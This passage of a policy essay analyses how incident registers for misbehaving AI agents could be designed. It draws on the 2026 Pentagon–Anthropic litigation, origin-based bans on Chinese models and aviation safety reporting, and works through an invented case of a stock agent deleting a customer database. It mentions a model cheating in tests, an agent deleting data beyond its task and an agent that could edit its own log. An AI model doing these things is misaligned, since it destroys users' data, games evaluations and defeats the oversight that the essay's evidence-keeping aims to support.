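In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic by a different route. It had wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Just over an hour later Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic received formal notice on March 4. According to Lawfare, the only known earlier public use of such powers was a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

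Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also held that the government should have let the company respond before the designation, because the government had not shown an emergency. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

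The Pentagon justified the designation in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version first. By the end of the case, the government had stopped defending the claim. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake in a letter if the Pentagon had shown it the memo in advance.

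Lin cited *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), which concerned something very like a no-rehire record. A police chief had put up notices in a small town's liquor shops naming a woman who supposedly drank too much, and state law then barred the shops from serving her. The Supreme Court held that she should have had notice and a hearing first. Nine days before Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had applied similar reasoning to Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. This constitutional duty binds governments, not private associations. A public body that kept a register of AI systems could therefore owe Pellow & Dray a hearing that the wholesalers' association would not, at least if an entry deprived them of a legal right such as the right to compete for government contracts.

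On September 25, the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, decided Anthropic's other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The statute normally requires notice and a chance to respond first, but it lets an agency delay both when national security is urgently at stake. The majority held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. It also thought the Pentagon had good grounds for concern. Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute about a military operation overseas had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it.

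The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as looking at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was concerned with deliberate, deceptive sabotage. CCIA, a trade body that had supported Anthropic in court, fears that agencies could now treat a supplier's openly stated contract terms as a security risk. That fear seems reasonable, because the majority's reading lets an agency exclude a company that has deceived nobody.

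The Pentagon's timetable makes the urgency harder to accept. It planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and on March 4 one of its senior officials wrote to Anthropic about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why officials could not have spent one week of those six months reading a reply. The long transition doesn't prove that they saw no danger, since replacing software that a military depends on takes time.

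On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

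### Excluding models by origin

Governments can also exclude an AI system that has done nothing wrong. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The committees' Republican chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The bar would depend on where a model came from, so it would cover a Chinese model with no record of misbehavior but not Grok 4.7, which cheated in half of its runs in Gray Swan's tests.

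The chairs do have an argument for ignoring past conduct. They say Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary tests may not detect, and an incident record doesn't help before the first incident. They also compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which took years and billions of dollars to remove. A record of deleted databases wouldn't measure that kind of dependence.

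But a rule about origin has the same problem as a no-rehire record, because models can be hard to identify. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the report's examples of American companies using Chinese models, which are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding platform Cursor. The committees found much of this use hard to track, and fine-tuning or renaming a model can hide where it came from. If Pellow & Dray replaced Tessamine 2 with a renamed Chinese model, a federal contractor that used Stockhand could break the rule without knowing it.

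## How could a record be designed without discouraging reports?

Any register of AI misconduct, public or private, depends on people sending in reports, and the seller of the system involved often knows the most about an incident. Anthropic, for example, was the only party that knew its model had sent the false tip in Philadelphia. But a seller has a reason not to report an incident if the report could get its product excluded.

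Suppose again that Pellow & Dray have 50 customers who each pay £1,800 a year. One night they notice that Stockhand has deleted a customer's database, and they restore it from a backup before anyone arrives at the customer's office. If they report this to an exclusion list, they lose 20 customers, worth £36,000 a year. If they keep quiet and somebody finds out later, they lose 30 customers, worth £54,000 a year. On money alone, reporting pays only if the chance of discovery is above two in three, which seems unlikely for a deletion that nobody else saw. If they could report to a findings exchange and lose only two customers, worth £3,600 a year, reporting would pay whenever the chance of discovery was above one in fifteen.

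These figures are invented, and some firms would report out of conscience or because a law required it. But American hospitals kept suspensions short to avoid reporting doctors, so the incentive is real. Sellers have other reasons not to report. Ezell and colleagues point out that companies don't know what liability they take on when they document and share an incident, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that firms may under-report for fear of exposing trade secrets.

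The objection applies less to customers. Wexcombe Tiles loses nothing if other wholesalers drop Stockhand, although its office manager may not want it known that she let the agent delete things. An exclusion list would therefore probably still receive customer complaints, but it would leave out many near misses and most of what sellers discover themselves.

### How aviation protects people who report

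In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with pilots at other airlines, according to General Aviation News (2012). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. The programme received no reports, because pilots would not admit mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences.

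Distrust of the FAA was a problem as well as fear of punishment. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed that the agency had manipulated or left out the data they gave it. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the pilots' union insisted that someone other than the FAA receive reports. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over that role in 1976.

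NASA's staff read each report, may phone the reporter with questions, and then remove everything that could identify the people involved. The FAA doesn't ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA can still record a violation it learns about from another source, such as a controller. But it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence if they broke the rule inadvertently, sent NASA a report within 10 days and had no other violation on record from the previous five years. This waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name.

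Eisenbraun reports that before the aviation organisations would recommend the scheme to their members, they also got airline names and the make and model of aircraft excluded from the database. This presumably reassured airlines and manufacturers, but it also meant that nobody could use the database to decide which aircraft to avoid.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, engineers and certain other staff to report significant risks within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the regulator. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, it must normally send preliminary results within 30 days of the original report. Employers may not penalise staff over what a report reveals. Subject to national criminal law, governments may not take proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only from a report. People lose these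 protections if they break the rules wilfully or show severe disregard for an obvious risk. The Regulation doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing. Britain has kept much the same protections in *Article 16 Protection of the information source*.

Unlike those in the original NASA database, the European reports include an aircraft's make, model and serial number. Regulators may also take any action that safety requires, so they could ground an aircraft because of a report without punishing the pilot who sent it. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the Regulation as evidence that the law can require people to report without punishing them for what they report, and suggest a similar approach for the EU's AI Act.

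The two would be harder to separate for Stockhand. Jonas Dray co-owns the company that sells the agent, whereas a pilot who reports a faulty altimeter doesn't own the airliner. Even if nobody fined Dray or took him to court, withdrawing Stockhand would cost him much of his income. A scheme for AI systems would therefore have to reduce the loss from withdrawal, for example by limiting the withdrawal to one version and ending it soon after a repair.

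### Does protection increase reporting?

The best evidence is that reports began to arrive once NASA took charge in 1976. But pilots got a new recipient for their reports, strong immunity and their own organisations' endorsement at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. The annual number of reports later rose from about 3,000 to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, but this is weaker evidence because air traffic also grew over those decades. Immunity can't be the whole explanation. According to AOPA, NASA received 94,302 reports in 2017, and about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules.

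The number of reports sent to Europe's central database each year rose from just over 200,000 in 2015, when the Regulation took effect, to 291,458 in 2019. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that growth in traffic didn't fully explain the rise. But the Regulation introduced common reporting standards along with the protections, and the Commission couldn't establish whether employers were obeying the rule against punishing staff. In one workshop, only 4 of 31 industry participants knew that their country had a body to enforce that rule. The extra reports may also have only added paperwork, and the Commission drew no firm conclusion about whether the Regulation had reduced accidents.

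The evaluation also found a discouragement unrelated to blame. In a workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to a report after they sent it. An association of wholesalers could avoid this fairly easily by telling each reporter what it did with the report.

This evidence makes it likely that people report more when the recipient can't punish them. It is weaker evidence about companies, since the aviation schemes mainly protect individuals. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 AI leaders and specialists, who ranked trusted systems for sharing incidents and threats as their second most important priority. That ranking doesn't establish whether their companies would report their own failures.

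### The case for consequences

A scheme that never acts on a report can leave a dangerous system in use. If Pellow & Dray report the overnight deletion and nothing follows, they may postpone the repair, and the next customer may not have a backup. The FAA made a similar complaint in 1979. It believed that it couldn't enforce its rules properly because everyone involved in an incident had immunity if one person reported it in time. Its head, Langhorne Bond, wanted to abolish what he called "blanket immunity", but pilots' organisations objected strongly and he settled for a compromise.

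The complaint has some merit, but a scheme can respond to a hazard without punishing the person who reported it. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards, and in 1979 one alert led a major airport to resurface a runway that was slippery when wet. By 2017, NASA had received over 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alerts, or about one for every 230 reports. An association could likewise file most reports without publicizing them and issue a warning only when other customers were in danger.

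A private association can't promise immunity from lawsuits, and the draft SAFE scheme doesn't offer it, but the association could also keep its strongest warnings for sellers who hid a known fault. Pellow & Dray would then have more to lose by keeping quiet. The association would need good evidence of what the company knew and when, and accusing it of hiding a fault could easily lead to a defamation claim.

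### What to put in an entry

Nobody has tested the following choices in a no-rehire system for AI, so they are only proposals.

The first choice is the threshold for an entry. An association could accept any worrying event, including near misses, or only confirmed harm. A low threshold would let in the overnight deletion, but somebody would have to read many trivial complaints. A high threshold would reduce that work but miss early signs of trouble. It seems best to make filing easy and set a higher threshold for warnings that name a product.

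The association must also decide how much proof to require before it records a report. The FAA's experience suggests that waiting for an investigation can leave many incidents uncounted. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, explains that until 1985 the agency's database of near collisions contained only reports that inspectors had investigated. Inspectors never investigated some reports, and others never reached headquarters. The FAA later raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475, and its count for 1984 from 299 to 589. Before these corrections, it had cited a supposed fall in near collisions as evidence that flying was still safe after it fired most of its air traffic controllers. The association should therefore log reports when they arrive and mark them as unverified. To limit the harm from false reports, it could hide the seller's name until somebody checks the evidence.

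For Stockhand, that evidence would include the instruction, the agent's steps and the hosting company's log. Ezell and colleagues would add the exact versions of the model, agent and tools, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. They also want developers to keep a log of changes so investigators can see whether a recent update caused the problem. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between the tools an agent could use and those it did use, and between how independently it was meant to act and how independently it acted. They also want to know whose permissions it was using. If Stockhand had the office manager's own login, Wexcombe may need to change how it sets up accounts as well as which agent it buys.

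An agent that can edit its own log can ruin the evidence, so a copy should be kept where the agent can't reach it. This adds to the privacy risk, because a full log may contain customers' details and access tokens that would let a reader into Wexcombe's systems. Pustozerova and colleagues also describe an attacker who causes an incident just to make a company disclose its secrets in the report. Sharing only a redacted log reduces both risks, but other members then have to trust it or pay someone to check it. Some approved customers also have agreements under which OpenAI or Anthropic stores none of their data by default, which protects privacy but may leave nothing to investigate.

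Finally, the entry could name the whole brand, one version of the agent, or the version together with its model, instructions and permissions. An entry for the whole brand is easy to find but unfairly covers repaired versions. An entry for the full configuration is the most accurate, but a small change to the configuration would make it hard to tell whether the entry still applied. An entry such as "Stockhand 1.4 on the January version of Tessamine 2, with permission to delete" is probably precise enough for most buyers.

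### Hearing from the seller

The association could notify Pellow & Dray and Tessamine Labs before members see the report, when members see it, or only if someone complains. Early notice catches mistakes and lets the seller start a repair, but it delays the warning and gives a dishonest seller time to change the product's name. Ten days' notice might be reasonable for an ordinary report, but if Stockhand were deleting databases every day, the association should warn members immediately.

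A right of reply has fewer drawbacks. The association could print the seller's answer beside the report or merge the two into a single account. Printing them separately makes more work for readers but is more honest when the facts are in doubt. Pustozerova and colleagues note that people involved in an incident may have different accounts of it, none of which everyone accepts. The reply would need the same privacy checks as the report, because Pellow & Dray might quote a customer's prompt to defend themselves.

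If the two sides still disagree, somebody has to decide what the entry says. Members could vote, but some might sell competing agents or want a discount from Pellow & Dray. An outside reviewer would be fairer but more expensive. At £600 a day, a two-day review would cost £1,200. Fifty reviews a year would cost the forty wholesalers £1,500 each, nearly as much as a Stockhand subscription. They could save money by reviewing only disputed reports and those that might lead to a warning.

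Corrections must reach everyone who read the original entry, as some laws on employment records require, so the association would have to log who looked up which entries. That log would also be sensitive, because it would show which products each wholesaler was thinking of buying. Only the association's staff should see it.

### Ending an entry and acting on it

An entry could expire on a fixed date, when the seller releases a new version, or when the new version passes a test. A fixed date is simple but doesn't depend on whether anyone has repaired the fault. Expiry on release would let Pellow & Dray clear their record by changing a version number. A test is better evidence, but it costs money, and the association would have to repeat it after Tessamine Labs retrained the model.

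The association must also choose who may search the entries. A public register would help people outside the trade, but sellers would have more to fear from reporting to it. Restricting access may lead to franker reports. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes closed schemes within individual airlines that collect information people might not report in volume to a national system. Under the European Union rules, regulators can see the whole database, while airlines and manufacturers must request information. They normally get details only about their own equipment, operations or field, and may not use the information for commercial purposes. These limits would be too strict for a wholesaler that wants to check an agent before buying it. The association could let members search for any product they use or are considering.

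Removing names would do little to hide who was involved at a firm as small as Pellow & Dray. A Commission report on EU Monitor found that readers of anonymised aviation reports could still identify the people involved, especially in small organisations.

The most important design choice for reporting, and also for competition law, is what a listing requires members to do. It could require nothing, or it could require them to record what they decided, suspend the product or refuse it altogether. Recording a decision takes a few minutes and makes a warning harder to ignore. Joint suspension or refusal would protect members who never read the reports, but it could be an unlawful boycott and would give sellers the strongest reason to hide their mistakes.

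### Wexcombe's report under three designs

The table compares three of the many ways to combine these choices: a findings exchange, a safety notice about one version (like a product recall) and a binding exclusion list. The last row uses the same invented £54,000 loss for a fault that Pellow & Dray hide, and assumes a safety notice would lose them five customers, or £9,000.

| | Findings exchange | Version-specific notice | Binding exclusion list |
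|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to an entry? | A member's report | A reviewer confirms the fault | A panel upholds the report |
| What must members do? | Nothing | Record their decision | Stop using Stockhand |
| When does it end? | The name goes when nobody uses version 1.4; the lesson stays | When nobody uses version 1.4 | When the panel removes it |
| What does a later buyer learn? | What happened and what the seller replied | Which version failed and which passed a test | Whether Stockhand is on the list |
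| When does reporting pay? | Chance of discovery above 1 in 15 | Above 1 in 6 | Above 2 in 3 |

In the findings exchange, Wexcombe files its report on March 6, three days after the deletion. The association blacks out the customers' names and asks Pellow & Dray and Tessamine Labs for replies. On March 16, members can read that Stockhand deleted a database while merging duplicates, and that Pellow & Dray blame the broad permissions Wexcombe gave it. In April, Pellow & Dray release version 1.5, which asks before deleting anything, and add this to the entry. A wholesaler who looks up Stockhand the following March learns all this and that nobody has independently tested the repair. If Pellow & Dray have renamed the agent Shelfmate, she won't find the incident under that name, but she can find it by searching for deleted databases, and the lesson about permissions still applies.

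Under the second design, a reviewer runs version 1.4 on copies of a sample database. It deletes four copies in 200 merges, a rate of 2%. On March 20 the association issues a notice advising members to remove Stockhand's permission to delete until a later version has passed the test. Each member decides what to do. Pellow & Dray submit version 1.5 in April. If it still had the same 2% fault, it would have a 36% chance of getting through 50 merges without a deletion, but only a 5% chance of getting through 150, so the reviewer runs 150. Version 1.5 passes, and the reviewer adds the result to the notice, which stays open only for version 1.4. A buyer the following March learns which version failed, which one passed and on which model. If Tessamine Labs has retrained the model since then, she also knows the test is out of date.

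The notice gives her the most useful information of the three, but it may be hard to produce. Pellow & Dray could replace version 1.4 for every customer overnight, leaving the reviewer nothing to test unless someone had kept a copy. The fault might also depend on something specific to Wexcombe's database. If 200 merges on the sample went smoothly, there would be no notice, even though Wexcombe had lost its data.

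With a binding exclusion list, a panel hears both sides and lists Stockhand on April 10. Every member has to cancel, including one that lets the agent read its data but not change anything. Pellow & Dray release version 1.5 and apply for removal, which they get a year later if they are still in business. Until then, a buyer who checks the list learns that she may not use Stockhand. If she checks after the removal, she finds nothing and can't tell a repaired agent from one that never failed. The list would protect a busy wholesaler who never reads reports, which neither of the other designs is sure to do. But the next time Pellow & Dray have to restore a customer's database overnight, they will have a reason to keep quiet about it, because the first report led to all those cancellations.

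The wholesalers could start with a findings exchange, then add notices for the few faults that a reviewer can reproduce. To find out whether the notices discouraged reports, they could count the reports from sellers before and after the change, and how many of those concerned near misses that no customer had noticed.
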